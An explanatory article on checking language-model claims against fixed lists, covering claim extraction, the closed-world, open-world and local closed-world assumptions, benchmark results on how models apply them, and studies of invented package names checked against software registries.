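# Closed-world verification of language model claims and how it fails

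## What it means to check a claim against a list

Closed-world verification checks text written by a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to generate more. A language model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. A closed-world checker compares each statement with an approved list of facts or names and accepts it only if it matches an entry. It treats everything else as false, or at least as unfit to pass on to a reader. An open-world checker instead searches more widely for evidence, such as on the web, and leaves a statement undecided when it finds none.

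False output has had legal consequences. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its support chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2025 a US court sanctioned three lawyers over a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which an AI system had invented. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) cites both cases, along with a public database that by May 2026 held more than 1,400 court rulings on filings with AI-invented citations. A check against the airline's own fare rules might have stopped the first error, and a search in a register of judgments would very likely have caught the second.

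Developers check claims against many kinds of list, including registries of software packages, bibliographic databases and encyclopaedias. Some use a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

### The steps of a checker

A claim is a single statement from the model's output that can be true or false. A checker first extracts the claims from the text and normalises their names and numbers. It then matches each claim to an entry on the list and reaches a verdict. Finally, it emits the claim, flags it, or abstains (declines to answer).

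In Gupta's system, a conventional program works out the best credit cards for a household's spending, a language model writes the explanation, and a checker tests the explanation before the user sees it. The checker's list contains the cards, spending categories and numbers in the program's results, along with an identifier for each piece of evidence. Alongside its prose, the model has to declare which cards, numbers and evidence each claim relies on. The checker tests whether the evidence exists, whether the names are on the list, whether the numbers are on the list, and whether the evidence is of the right type. For example, a claim that one card beats another must cite a comparison. In an illustrative trace, a claim that one card earns $1,031.00 passes all four tests. A claim that another card beats Amex Gold on dining by $691.60 fails because Amex Gold, though a real card, is not in this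 household's results and so is not on the list.

Most checkers have to start from ordinary prose, and they usually use a language model to extract the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft Research method. It splits an answer into sentences, discards those with nothing verifiable, sets aside any whose ambiguity the context cannot resolve, and rewrites the rest as standalone claims. On answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, the source text supported 99% of Claimify's claims, against 89% for the weakest method they compared. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, found a similar spread with newer models, from 91% to nearly 100%. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns veterinary answers, reports a hand check of 120 extractions that found problems in 11, including five where the meaning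 had shifted slightly.

Extractors often drop context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that describes John Smith defending government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor may keep only "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find evidence that he opposes the regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate.

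Normalising means giving each thing one standard name. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two extracted triples, one with "Obama" and "born in", the other with "Barack Obama" and "place of birth". The strings alone don't show that the triples concern the same person or the same relation. One name can also refer to different things. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) notes that "Jordan" may be a basketball player or a country. Numbers also need a standard form. Gupta's checker compared them character by character, so 2400.0 did not match 2400.00. In a sample of 25 claims, three human raters unanimously accepted four that the checker had rejected, mostly for reasons of this kind.

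The matcher is the component that decides whether a claim means the same as an entry in the list. It may only have to find an identifier in a set, or it may have to compare the meanings of two differently worded sentences, which is much harder. Every part of a claim needs support. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, gave eight commercial models mixed scientific claims, whose most prominent part agreed with the evidence while a less prominent part contradicted it. All eight models rejected these less often than ordinary false claims. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of the ordinary false claims and 61% of the mixed ones.

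A language model can also give the verdict, but some designers use ordinary program code instead. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against a fixed collection of rules. Its language model receives five retrieved rules at a time and can cite only those. When the system cannot reach a verdict, it outputs nothing or abstains.

How to handle a failed claim is a separate choice from how to check it. Gupta's system returns a failed claim to the model once, with the specific error, and drops it if it fails again. After that one repair, 54% of the claims from Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed, as did 28% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All 841 of Sonnet's failed claims cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also contained an unlisted number, so these pass rates do not measure how often a model invents things. A quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations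 had no surviving claims, so a system like this needs something else to show the user.

### What a missing entry means

When a claim matches no entry on the list, the verdict depends on what the checker assumes about missing entries. Under the closed-world assumption, a claim is false if it is not on the list and does not follow from it. Under the open-world assumption, such a claim is unknown. Under the local closed-world assumption, it is false only if it concerns a kind of fact for which someone has declared the list complete, and otherwise unknown.

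Reiter (1977) formalized the closed-world rule in *On Closed World Data Bases* and illustrated it with an airline's database. The airline records all its flights and the cities they connect, so if there is no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, it is reasonable to conclude that the flight does not connect them. The rule can give false results when a list is incomplete. Nickel and colleagues report that Freebase, a large public knowledge graph of the time, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it. A closed-world reading would make every possible claim about where those people were born false, even though each of them was born somewhere.

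Suppose that one database holds both lists, and that its owner has declared it complete for flights only. The three assumptions then give these verdicts on two claims with no entry:

| Claim | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse | False | Unknown | False |
| A certain chemist was born in Lyon | False | Unknown | Unknown |

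Language models do not apply the local rule reliably. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, gave six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta the same facts under each of the three assumptions, and told them which kinds of fact were complete. When the local rule made a missing fact false, five of the six gave the right answer between 5% and 62% of the time, and several often answered "unknown" instead. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, was right in nearly every case, so the questions were answerable. The other models' errors are a reason to put the rule in program code where the list's structure allows it.

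A checker also needs a policy for unknown claims. Liu, Rao and colleagues write the two main assumptions as rules that either accept or reject a claim. Their closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. Their open-world rule rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it, so it accepts anything the evidence does not mention. Reporting a claim as "undecided" is a weaker judgment than either rule makes. Blocking a claim is also weaker than calling it false, and the wording shown to the user should reflect that difference.

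### False, unsupported and fabricated claims

Suppose a model has no information about where a little-known chemist was born and makes up the answer "Lyon". The claim is fabricated, and if the list has no entry for the chemist, it is also unsupported. It would still be true if the chemist happened to come from Lyon. Whether a claim is false depends on the facts, whether it is supported depends on the available evidence, and whether it is fabricated depends on how the model produced it.

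Published definitions often fail to separate false claims from unverifiable ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines factual fabrication as a response that appears factual but cannot be verified against known real-world evidence. Under that definition, a true statement about an obscure person counts as a fabrication if there are too few records to verify it. *HAD* (2025) also includes unverifiability in its definition, but it usefully distinguishes invented entities from invented statements about real ones. A list of names can expose an invented person or product, but it can't expose a made-up quotation from someone on the list.

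*LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its fact-checking model to distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. The model may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the model must answer "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses the two and overcounts false claims. A closed-world checker deliberately treats unsupported claims as false, and whether this is justified depends on how complete its list is. Either way, the evidence doesn't show how the language model came to write the claim, so fabrication remains an inference.

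### How often an accepted claim can be false

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets a false claim through, and a false rejection blocks or flags a true one.

Take a claim that the checker has accepted. If the extracted version carries the full meaning of the original sentence, if the matching entry says the same thing, and if the entry is true, then the original is true as well. An accepted claim can therefore be false only if the extraction failed, the match was wrong or the entry was wrong. Let *x*, *m* and *w* be the shares of accepted claims with each of these faults. Then:

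share of accepted claims that are false ≤ *x* + *m* + *w*

With rates of 1%, 2% and 1%, at most 4% of accepted claims are false. The true figure may be lower, because one claim can have two faults and a claim with a fault can be true by luck. The limit holds even if the faults are not independent.

Sampling the entries gives an estimate of *w*. Nickel and colleagues cite an accuracy of 99% for Freebase, which would put *w* at about 1% if accepted claims drew evenly on all entries. The checker uses a snapshot, a fixed copy of the list, so entries that were right on the snapshot's date may also have gone out of date since.

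The value of *m* depends on both the matcher and what the model writes. Suppose a checker accepts every true claim and, through wrong matches, 2% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 902, of which 2 are false. If only 100 are true, it accepts 118, of which 18, or 15%, are false. A value of *m* measured on a test set therefore applies only to a model that makes false claims about as often as they appear in the test set.

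Extraction is the hardest of the three to measure. Claimify's 99% figure measures how often the text supported the extracted claims, but the limit depends on whether those claims leave out anything that could make the text false. If a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921, an extractor may keep only that she won it. The text supports the shorter claim and a list of laureates confirms it, so the wrong year goes undetected (she won it in 1903). Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this by restoring the missing context and checking each claim again with Google searches. The two verdicts disagreed, in either direction, for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the searches, but it suggests that *x* can be well above 1%.

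The limit does not cover claims that the extractor misses. Claimify captured 88% of the verifiable details in its test sentences, and another method, VeriScore, captured 56%. If a system shows the user the whole text, that text includes the missed details, which the system hasn't checked. Gupta found a similar gap when one claim passed because the model had declared no names or numbers to compare with the list, although all three raters rejected the claim. He warns against presenting a "verified" label as a guarantee of complete accuracy.

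### How many true claims a checker rejects

A true claim passes if the list contains it and the matcher recognises it there. Coverage is the share of true claims that the list contains. Matcher recall is the share of those listed truths that the matcher recognises. Assuming sound extraction, and leaving aside the few true claims that pass through a wrong match:

share of true claims rejected = 1 − coverage × matcher recall

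If the list contains 80% of true claims and the matcher finds 90% of those, the checker accepts 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of true claims. It rejects the other 28%, made up of 20% that the list lacks and 8% that the matcher misses. A perfect matcher would still reject the 20%. Freebase gives a birthplace for only 29% of the people in it, so the same matcher would reject 74% of true birthplace claims if the claims were spread evenly over those people.

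*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a list's recall as the number of statements on it divided by the number that a perfect list would contain. If Marie Curie received 37 awards and the list has two, the recall for her awards is about 5%. For checking a model's claims, the coverage that matters is the share of the model's true claims that are on the list. This usually differs from recall, because users ask more about famous people and lists tend to cover them better. Recall itself can be hard to measure, because for some relations nobody can say what the perfect list would be. A person's siblings can be counted, but it is unclear how many hobbies Einstein had if he played the violin and also went for walks.

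The loss also affects how reliably a flag indicates a false claim. If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and a checker rejects 28% of the true claims and all of the false ones, it blocks 252 true claims and 100 false ones, so about 72% of the claims it blocks are true.

A more lenient matcher would recognise more of the listed truths but also accept more wrong matches. When Liu, Rao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash stricter and looser instructions, the changes reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Adding entries to the list reduces false rejections without loosening the matcher, though each new entry can be wrong or go out of date.

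## When a missing fact may be counted as false

A gap in a list leads to a false rejection only if the checker treats the missing entry as evidence against the claim. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, logicians and database researchers worked out when this is justified. It depends on what the list's owner knows about its completeness, and on whether the entries are all plain facts or include statements of the form "A or B".

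### The closed-world assumption as a formal rule

Reiter treats a database as a set of logical sentences. Some are atomic facts, which apply one relation to named things, such as "Air Canada flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver". Others are general rules, such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals". Write DB ⊢ F if the fact F follows from the database by logical proof, and DB ⊬ F if it does not. The closed-world assumption adds the negation (¬) of every atomic fact that does not follow:

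closed-world database = DB ∪ {¬F : F is an atomic fact and DB ⊬ F}

The system then answers questions from this enlarged database. In one of Reiter's examples there are four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the database contains no record that c or d does not teach B. The closed-world rule gives the expected answer, c and d.

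Someone would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand to get that answer without the rule. Negative facts soon outnumber positive ones. An airline with 1,000 flights and 200 airports would record 1,000 connections, but it would need almost 40 million negative facts to cover every flight and pair of airports. The closed-world rule lets it leave these out. Reiter proved that a program can answer such questions from the positive facts alone. In this example, the program takes the set of all teachers and removes those who teach B. A checker needs only a failed lookup to apply the rule.

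The rule assumes complete knowledge of the subject. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not use the rule, because a missing entry would mean "no" in some places and "don't know" in others. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, give the timetable as the classic case where the assumption holds. A timetable lists the connections that exist, and readers infer that there are no others. The operator who prints it also decides which services run. Razniewski and colleagues give similar examples, including student records, since nobody becomes a student without formally signing up. In such domains, the act that makes a fact true also creates the entry, whereas a person's birth does not create an entry in a knowledge graph.

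### Databases that contain an "or"

Even a correct database can become contradictory under the closed-world rule. Suppose it contains only the sentence "A or B". This sentence implies neither A nor B, so the rule adds both "not A" and "not B", which together contradict "A or B". In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepted whatever follows from the database would accept every claim.

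Another of Reiter's examples shows how easily this can arise. A database covers four people and two cities. It places the first person in one city and the second in the other, and has a rule that everybody is in one of the two. An open-world system can answer only that the third person is in one city or the other. A system using the closed-world rule would conclude that the person is in neither.

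Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database remains consistent after the closed-world rule adds its negations. A Horn database may contain facts, if-then rules with a single conclusion, and denials, but no sentence that states a choice between positive facts.

A model of a database is a set of atomic facts that satisfies every sentence in the database when all other atomic facts are false. If the database is Horn and consistent, the facts common to all its models are exactly the facts it proves, and they form a model themselves. The facts it doesn't prove can therefore all be false at once. This fails for "A or B", which has three models: A alone, B alone, and both. These have no fact in common, and "A or B" is false if neither fact is true.

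A package registry or a collection of knowledge-graph triples consists of plain facts and is therefore Horn. Counting missing facts as false becomes unsafe when a list contains uncertain records, such as a paper that could be by either of two researchers with the same name.

In 1982, Jack Minker proposed a repair, the generalised closed-world assumption. When the database does not prove an atomic fact F, the system may add "not F" only if the database proves K whenever it proves "F or K". Here K is one or more other atomic facts joined by "or". In the example, the database proves "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, so the system may not deny either one. It may still deny an unrelated fact C, because any provable "or" statement that includes C can also be proved with C removed.

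An equivalent definition uses minimal models, which are models that would stop satisfying the database if any fact were removed. The system may deny a fact only if it is absent from all of them. "A or B" has two minimal models, A alone and B alone, so A and B each appear in one and C appears in neither. A checker using Minker's rule would report A and B as unknown and C as false. The rule does not settle whether A and B are both true, but a later extension to combinations of facts lets the system deny that both are.

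### Negation as failure

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978), published in the same volume as Reiter's paper, presents a version of the idea for running programs. It lets a program conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Reiter's rule depends on what cannot be proved, which no program can decide in general, as Apt and Bol point out. Clark's rule instead requires the search for a proof to end in failure after a finite number of steps.

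Reiter's assumption and Clark's rule differ on a program whose only rule is "p if p". No proof of p exists, so p is false under Reiter's assumption, but the search for a proof loops forever, so Clark's rule leaves p undecided. The two rules agree on a lookup in a finite list, because the lookup always ends. But a registry query that times out has not failed in Clark's sense, so a checker should not treat it as a missing entry.

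Clark justified the rule by strengthening the database. For example, "a flight serves meals if it goes from Boston to Los Angeles" becomes "a flight serves meals if *and only if* it goes from Boston to Los Angeles". He called the result the completed database, and showed that negation as failure treats a fact as false only if the completed database implies that it is false. Jaffar (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs, that the search for an atomic fact fails if the completed database implies that the fact is false. So a denial based on a failed search is an ordinary deduction with "only if" as an extra premise, which whoever runs the checker has to be able to defend.

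The completed database also needs equality rules, so that different names refer to different things. Prose often uses several names for the same thing, so a checker has to normalise names before it infers anything from a failed search.

Negation as failure can also give wrong answers to questions that don't name a specific thing. Apt and Bol use a program with two sentences: zero is a zero, and a number is positive if it is not a zero. When a user asks whether 7 is positive, the search for "7 is a zero" fails, so the program answers yes. When the user asks whether anything is positive, the program searches for a zero, finds one, and answers no. Most systems that run Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, give both answers. Clark's remedy was to apply negation as failure only to statements that name everything they are about. A checker can reject "flight 103 goes to Toulouse" because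 the entry is missing. But it has to find a flight to Toulouse to reject "no flight goes to Toulouse", and it has to rule out every flight on the list to accept that claim.

### Why a new fact can overturn a verdict

In ordinary logic, new information never removes an old conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and reasoning that treats missing facts as false lacks it. Suppose a database contains only the rule "p if q". The system cannot prove p, so it concludes "not p". If someone then adds q, the system can prove p and must withdraw "not p".

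Apt and Bol distinguish two situations in which a missing fact is counted as false. In the first, the information is complete, as in a timetable. Someone could in principle list all the missing connections, so the closed-world rule is only a shorter way of recording them. In the second, the information is incomplete, and the system draws a conclusion that later information may overturn. For example, it concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraws that conclusion when the fact that Tweety is a penguin is added. A checker that rejects a birthplace because it is unlisted is in the second situation, even if its code is identical to that of a timetable lookup.

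Razniewski and colleagues decline to name an incomplete entry in a real knowledge base because whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers filled in the gap. A closed-world checker would have rejected the missing facts before those edits and accepted them afterward, although nothing about the subjects had changed.

A rejection based on absence should include the date of the snapshot used, and a system that stores rejected claims should check them again when the list grows. Adding facts cannot undo an acceptance if the claim matches an entry or follows from rules that never test for absence. But new facts can undo "Tweety can fly", a positive claim that relies on there being no record that Tweety is an unusual bird. They can also undo conclusions drawn from a rule such as "a card with no recorded fee is free".

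### Declaring part of a list complete

Few databases are complete, but many have parts that are. In the 1986 conference paper *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, Motro proposed storing statements about which parts are complete. In his example, the owner of a database of music recordings might declare that it holds every recording on the CBS label and every recording of works by French composers, without claiming that the rest is complete.

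The system then answers each question and reports how complete the answer is. A request for recordings of Beethoven's Ninth on CBS falls entirely within the part declared complete, so the answer is complete. If the owner has declared the data complete for French and German composers, a request for all opera recordings gets a partially complete answer, which contains every recording of a French or German opera but may lack Italian ones. When a complete answer is empty, the system can tell the user authoritatively that no such recording exists. A checker needs the same guarantee of completeness before it can call an unlisted claim false.

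Motro stored statements about completeness in the same tables as the data. A row with "CBS" in the label column and an asterisk in every other column means that the table holds all CBS recordings. The database needs no theorem prover to show that an answer is complete. It runs each query over these special rows as well as the ordinary ones, and the answer is complete if the result includes a row made up entirely of asterisks.

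*Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (Levy, 1996) addresses the same problem. A later patent of Levy's, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (1999), describes a test based on updates, which checks whether inserting missing rows could change the answer. If the table already holds every CBS recording, any missing row must belong to another label and cannot affect the answer to a question about CBS, so that answer is complete.

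A program can also learn for itself where its information is complete. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a software agent for Unix. When the agent runs the command that lists every file in a directory, it learns which files are there and that there are no others. It stores facts in one database and records in a second where its information is complete. To judge a statement, the agent looks for it in the first database and returns the stored value if it finds one. If it doesn't, it checks the second database and answers "false" if the statement is covered there, or "unknown" if it isn't.

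The agent can also lose this local completeness. Suppose it has recorded the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them. It still has a full list of the files but no longer has all their current lengths. Moving a file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect, and measuring that file restores completeness. Moving a file out does not affect it. The method assumes that nothing changes without the agent recording it. This is rarely true on a shared computer, so in practice the agent attached expiry times to its records. Checkers that work from snapshots could also attach expiry times to declarations of completeness.

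A system can also use a record of where a source is complete to decide when to stop searching. In another of Golden and colleagues' examples, a software agent is searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If it checks with the airline and finds none, it can skip the travel agents, provided it has a record that the airline's answer covers all of the airline's own flights. Without that record, it has to try every travel agent in every directory.

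Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, extended Levy's approach into a general notation. They write a completeness statement as a relation followed by a condition, which they call a window of expertise. For a university phone list that covers everybody in computer science (CS), the statement is:

LCWA(Telephone(p, t), Department(p, CS))

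The statement means that if person p belongs to computer science, then t is one of p's numbers exactly when the list includes it. If the condition in such a statement is always true, the result is Reiter's closed world. A database with no such statements is fully open. Exact answers to complicated questions can take too long to compute, so Denecker and colleagues also give faster approximate methods. These may miss some answers that are certain, but they never present an uncertain answer as certain.

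Someone still has to establish that a declaration of completeness is true, and one way is to count. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a text stating that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. If a knowledge base lists 218 winners, it should reject any further candidate. Strictly, this works only if every listed winner is genuine, because a list of 218 with one wrong entry is missing a real winner. For some relations, a general rule fixes the number. Everybody has one birthplace, so one correct entry completes the list.

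Where nobody knows the true total, statistics can give an estimate. One method that Razniewski and colleagues describe borrows from ecology, where biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching, marking and recatching them. For a knowledge base that volunteers edit, the method treats each edit as a sighting. Let *D* be the number of members of a class on the list, *n* the number sighted during some period, and *f* the number sighted exactly once. Then:

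estimated true size = *D* / (1 − *f*/*n*)

If the list has 1,000 members, and volunteers edited 400 of them in a month, 100 of those only once, the estimated total is 1,000 / (1 − 100/400), or about 1,333. In experiments on Wikidata, a large volunteer-maintained knowledge graph, estimators of this type converged to the true number for five of eight classes. An estimate well above the current size is a reason not to declare the list complete, but it does not identify the missing members.

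### When one listed value stands for all of them

Large knowledge graphs rarely come with completeness statements, so their users often rely on a rule of thumb called the partial completeness assumption. If a graph lists at least one value of a relation for a subject, they assume it lists all of them. If it lists none, they treat the missing values as unknown. For example, if a graph lists one award for a scientist, they count any claim of another award as false, but if it lists no pets, they don't conclude that the scientist had none.

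Razniewski and colleagues report that the partial completeness assumption works well for relations with one or a few values per person, such as birthplace, nationality and gender. But it can fail even there. Their sample entry for Marie Curie lists Polish citizenship and two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so a checker using the assumption would reject the true claims that she held French citizenship and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

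A system can do better by combining the assumption with other clues. One is the subject's popularity, since volunteers tend to fill in the entries of famous people. Another is whether the number of values has stayed the same over recent editions of the graph. Researchers gave a rule-learning program clues like these, along with examples that people had labelled as complete or incomplete, and the program learned to predict which other entries were complete. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 90% and 100% for nine of the ten relations. It was lower for marriage, because it is hard to tell whether somebody has had another spouse. Even a good prediction is a weaker basis for calling a claim false than an owner's declaration.

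The phone list of Denecker and colleagues shows how the rules compare. It has one number for Bart Delvaux, 5985625, two for Lien Desmet and none for David Finner. A second table places Delvaux in computer science, Desmet in philosophy and Finner in biology. The phone list is complete for computer science only.

| Claim | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
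| Delvaux's number is 5985625 | True | True | True | True |
| Delvaux's number is 3962836 | False | Unknown | False | False |
| Desmet's number is 3212445 | False | Unknown | Unknown | False |
| Finner has a phone number | False | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Every rule accepts the listed number. The partial completeness assumption treats Desmet's two listed numbers as all she has, whereas the local rule gives "unknown" for any other number until someone confirms that the philosophy department's list is complete. The local rule would also give "unknown" for a person in neither table, because the system could not tell whether that person works in computer science.

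### How well language models apply the rules

A developer who uses a language model as the checker relies on it to follow whichever rule applies. ClosureBench, a benchmark by Belardinelli and colleagues, tests whether models do this. It has 320 scenarios in eight fields, including hospital access, finance and library services. Each scenario has an open, a closed and a local version, for a total of 960 questions.

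In one scenario, a rule allows a software service to go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. The service has passed its unit tests, but there is no record of approval. The right answer to whether it may go into production is "unknown" in the open version and "false" in the closed one. The answer is also "false" in the local version, because the prompt lists "may go into production" among the complete relations.

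A short program works out the correct label for each question. It first applies all the rules until they produce nothing new. If the statement is among the results, the label is "true". If the facts explicitly deny the statement, the label is "false". Otherwise the fact is missing, and the program applies that version's rule for missing facts.

The correct answer changes between versions in 192 of the scenarios. The other 128 are controls, whose answer is the same under every rule because the facts prove or disprove the statement. Belardinelli and colleagues count a scenario as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%, but on the 192 scenarios where the answer changes, it ranged from 18.23% to 99.31%. The table gives averages over three runs. Its last two columns cover missing facts in the local version.

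| Model | All questions | All three versions right (192 scenarios) | Local: "false" is correct | Local: "unknown" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
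| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because the controls inflate it. A program that ignored the prompt and always applied the same rule to missing facts would score 70% overall while getting none of the 192 scenarios fully right. Llama 4 Scout scored only about one point higher overall.

When a fact was missing in the local version, the only mistake both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium made was to answer "unknown" when the correct answer was "false". They did this even though the prompt said that a fact missing from a complete relation is false even without an explicit denial. A checker that blocks unknown claims would still block these claims, and only the wording of its verdict would change. A checker that lets unknown claims through would accept false claims that it could have caught with the list. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout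 also sometimes answered "false" when the relation was open and the correct answer was "unknown", an error that would make a checker reject true claims.

Belardinelli and colleagues then built three extensions in which the same judgment affects what an AI agent does. In the first, the model had to approve a request, deny it, or ask for more information. When the request should have been denied, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

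The second extension gives the model two sources, one complete for certain relations and one partial. A checker that consults both a registry and the web is in a similar position. DeepSeek V4 Flash counted a fact as false because it was missing from the partial source in about 30% of the relevant cases. Mistral Small made the opposite mistake in 77%, not counting a fact as false when it was missing from the complete source. Some models reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Mistral Medium's verdict was correct 92% of the time, but it got the verdict, the choice of source and the treatment of the missing fact all right only 79% of the time.

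In the third, the declared completeness changes during a three-turn conversation. At first no relation is complete, then all are, and finally only some are. The models nearly always revised their answer when they needed to. They made mistakes in the last turn, when the relation in question was still listed as complete and the answer should have stayed "false". DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly went back to "unknown" in 4% of these cases, Mistral Medium in 33%, Mistral Small in 79% and Llama 4 Scout in 97%. A checker that relied on one of the weaker models could lose valid rejections whenever its operator shortened the list of complete relations.

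Scores also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by only three points overall, but by 16 points on the 192 scenarios.

The benchmark uses formal prompts built from templates, so it does not measure how models handle ordinary prose, where they would also have to work out which relation a sentence is about. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and none is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Stronger models may well make fewer of these mistakes, since Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, already makes almost none. But the best and worst results both came from the Llama 4 family, so a developer who wants a model to apply these rules needs to test that particular model on questions whose answer depends on the rule.

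## Package names checked against software registries

A language model's claims that a software package exists come about as close to a closed world as any it makes. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name. The installer looks the name up in a registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Publishing a package creates its entry, so if a name has no entry, nobody can install that package from that registry. The lookup compares exact strings, so it needs none of the judgment about meaning that makes other matchers unreliable.

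A registry lookup verifies only that a package with this name exists in the registry. It doesn't verify that the package works as the model's output describes, or that its code is safe to run.

### How often models invent names

Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that does not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) was the first large study of the problem. The researchers gave 16 models coding questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers compared every suggested package name with a copy of the registries' lists dated 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the lists. The average rate of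 missing names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models.

Models often repeat the package names they invent. When Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Few of the names were simple misspellings, as only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package. Models also confused languages. 8.7% of the names belonged to real JavaScript packages, so a checker has to look in the registry for the right language.

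*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models produced 199,840 answers in April 2026. According to the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. The best rate had not improved, since GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, had a rate of 3.59%. However, DeepSeek's open model no longer lagged behind the commercial ones. Stronger models have come out since April, and their rates may differ.

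The rate of invented package names also depends heavily on the prompts. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks that mostly need well-known packages. None of the 1,134 answers contained an invented name. They also gave the models 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up packages, and 244 of the 600 answers contained invented names. If a checker made the same number of mistakes in both settings, its flags would be far less reliable in the first, where there are no invented names to catch.

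### What an old list gets wrong

The first three versions of Churilov's paper compared the names with fixed lists from 2025 and reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. For the fourth version, he checked the names against the live registries. The corrections show how many of the original flags arose because the lists were out of date.

He sent each name to two separate services per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both services reported it missing both times. If the services disagreed or a request failed, the verdict was "unknown". This follows Clark's condition that a search must finish before a program treats it as a failure.

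A package found in November may not have existed in April, so Churilov compared the creation date of each package he found with the time the model wrote its name. Packages that already existed by then had been flagged by mistake. For the newer ones, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it afterward. A November lookup alone would have counted 25 of these invented names as real.

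The table shows what happened to the mentions that the old lists had flagged.

| Model | Flagged with old lists | Correct import name | Package already existed | Name no registry accepts | Unknown or other | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,394 | 189 | 51 | 44 | 12 | 1,098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,866 | 202 | 63 | 169 | 25 | 1,407 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,974 | 207 | 77 | 49 | 16 | 1,625 |
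| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,531 | 164 | 63 | 36 | 17 | 1,251 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,190 | 144 | 45 | 7 | 12 | 982 |
| Total | 7,955 | 906 | 299 | 305 | 82 | 6,363 |

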